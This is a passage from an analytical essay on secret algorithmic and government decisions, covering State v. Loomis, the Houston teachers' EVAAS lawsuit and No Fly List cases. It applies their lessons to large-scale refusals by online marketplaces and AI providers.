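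### A secret score in a criminal sentence

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because the court may not see the withheld material either. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The scores rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its weighting of the risk factors as a trade secret.

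In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't check whether the COMPAS scores considered at his sentencing were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the inputs to the scores, which were his criminal record and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that he had seen the same COMPAS report the judge used. The judge had also said that he would have given the same sentence without the scores.

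The ruling did limit how Wisconsin judges may use COMPAS. They can't use the scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that contain the scores must also carry warnings, among them that the company hasn't disclosed how it calculates the scores and that some studies have raised questions about whether they overstate the risk for minority offenders.

Checking the inputs wouldn't reveal a faulty calculation, like the one in the refund gate that counted two returns twice. The warnings don't help much either, since a judge told that a score may be unreliable still can't tell whether it is wrong about the defendant. At least one independent person read everything in the security cases, whereas the judge in Loomis's case knew no more about the formula than Loomis did.

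### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

The Houston school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers whose scores were low. SAS, which made the program, kept the software secret from the teachers and the district. The teachers' union sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas refused to dismiss the union's claim that scoring teachers with secret software violated due process. An expert for the teachers examined some of the software under a confidentiality order during the lawsuit but couldn't reproduce the scores. The district didn't check the scores, and it was reluctant to correct known mistakes because each score depended on the others, so changing one would have meant recalculating them all. The court concluded that teachers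 had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right.

The court said that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and that if the policy was unfair, the remedy was to stop using secret scores to dismiss people. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to use such scores to end a teacher's employment while the teacher had no way to verify them.

The teachers did better than Loomis even though they risked losing their jobs and he lost his liberty. One difference is that the Wisconsin judge had other grounds for the sentence, while the Houston district could dismiss a teacher largely because of her score. The Wisconsin court was also satisfied that Loomis could verify the inputs, but the Texas court wanted the teachers to be able to verify the result. Finally, the teachers only had to show that their claim should go to trial, which is easier than overturning a sentence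 on appeal.

A zero-knowledge proof might have helped in both cases by showing that the company had applied one fixed formula to everyone, though not that the formula was any good.

Neither court gave the secrecy claims much scrutiny. Cofone and Strandburg argue that exposing a trade secret has harms and benefits that a court should weigh. Competitors may copy the work without paying for it, which discourages innovation, but they may also improve on it. The courts did not need to ask how much Northpointe or SAS would have lost if an independent expert had tested the whole program and reported the results.

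Recent lawsuits over AI may produce rulings on this point. In May 2025 a federal court in California let job applicants proceed as a group in a lawsuit claiming that Workday's hiring software discriminates by age. The lawsuit could force Workday to hand over evidence about how the software works, but the ruling didn't decide what an employer has to tell applicants the software rejects.

### Harm, proof and substitutes compared

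| Case | What was at stake | Who tested the need for secrecy | What the person got instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List before 2015 | Air travel | Nobody, since the policy covered everyone | A judge with a one-sided file | Unlawful |
| *Kashem* | Air travel | Judges, for each withheld reason | Summaries of varying detail, and a judge | Upheld |
| AF | Freedom of movement | Judges | A special advocate, but no adequate summary | Unlawful |
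| Loomis | Six years in prison | Nobody | Access to the inputs, and written warnings | Upheld |
| Houston teachers | Jobs | Nobody | Limited access for one expert | Claim allowed, then settled |
| Bank closure after a report | A bank account | Lawmakers, once for all reports | In Britain, an ombudsman | Secrecy required by law |

In the successful claims, the person had nothing specific to answer or check. The early No Fly complainants didn't know the allegations against them, AF didn't know the substance of the case against him, and the teachers couldn't work out how a score had been produced. In most of the cases the government won, the person had at least a partial summary or a list of inputs. Busic and the man who went to Yemen are exceptions, and the rulings against them are the hardest to defend. The degree of harm alone doesn't explain the results, because Loomis would then have had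 the strongest claim.

Courts seem to give too little weight to proof that secrecy is necessary. The best scrutiny came in *Kashem*, where the government had to justify each omission to a judge. Private companies that claimed trade secrets faced much less scrutiny, even though revealing a formula is unlikely to endanger anyone's life.

### From court cases to millions of small refusals

The American rulings rest on due process, which binds the government. Shops and AI providers don't have to meet that standard when they refuse someone, and most of their refusals do far less harm than a flight ban. They also make too many decisions to hold a hearing for each. If an online marketplace refused 1% of 10 million refund claims a year, an hour's hearing for each of the 100,000 refusals would occupy about 60 people full-time.

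But not all the substitutes need a hearing. The marketplace could apply the Ninth Circuit's two conditions to each reason category instead of each customer. It would probably find that a summary is safe for most categories, such as "return history", and the gate could fill in the details automatically. It might justify silence for a few, such as "this account is linked to a fraud ring that we are investigating". Suppose those few categories cover 5% of 100,000 refusals, and a fifth of the customers affected complain. An independent reviewer with access to the full file who spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 complaints would need 500 hours, less than a third of a working year.

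The reviewer would still have the weakness the Oregon court identified, because he would see only what the marketplace had recorded. He could partly compensate by asking the customer open questions, such as which accounts she has used and who else lives at her address, without telling her why.

The marketplace could also copy the rule in AF's case and pay any claim if it won't explain why it would deny it. For small claims, this might cost less than reviewing them. But cheats would then try to make their claims look like part of an investigation, so the marketplace could afford the rule only if that were hard to do. An AI provider would find the rule even harder to adopt, because it would have to answer requests it suspects are dangerous whenever it won't explain a refusal.

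The cases are also a poor guide to how often secret decisions are wrong. People sue only if they know about the decision, care enough about it, and can find a lawyer, which rules out almost everyone with a refused refund or a blocked prompt. The cases that reach a final ruling are an even less representative group. Of the thirteen people in *Latif*, several left the lawsuit once the government said that they weren't on the list, and the four who lost on appeal were people the government had reviewed again and decided to keep on it. Long, the truck driver, came off the No Fly List while his case was pending, and an appeals court at first ordered that part of the case dismissed. The Fourth Circuit reopened it only because the Supreme Court had since held that taking someone off the list doesn't necessarily end the case. If a government drops its weakest cases this way, it will win most of the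 rest, however many mistakes the list contains.
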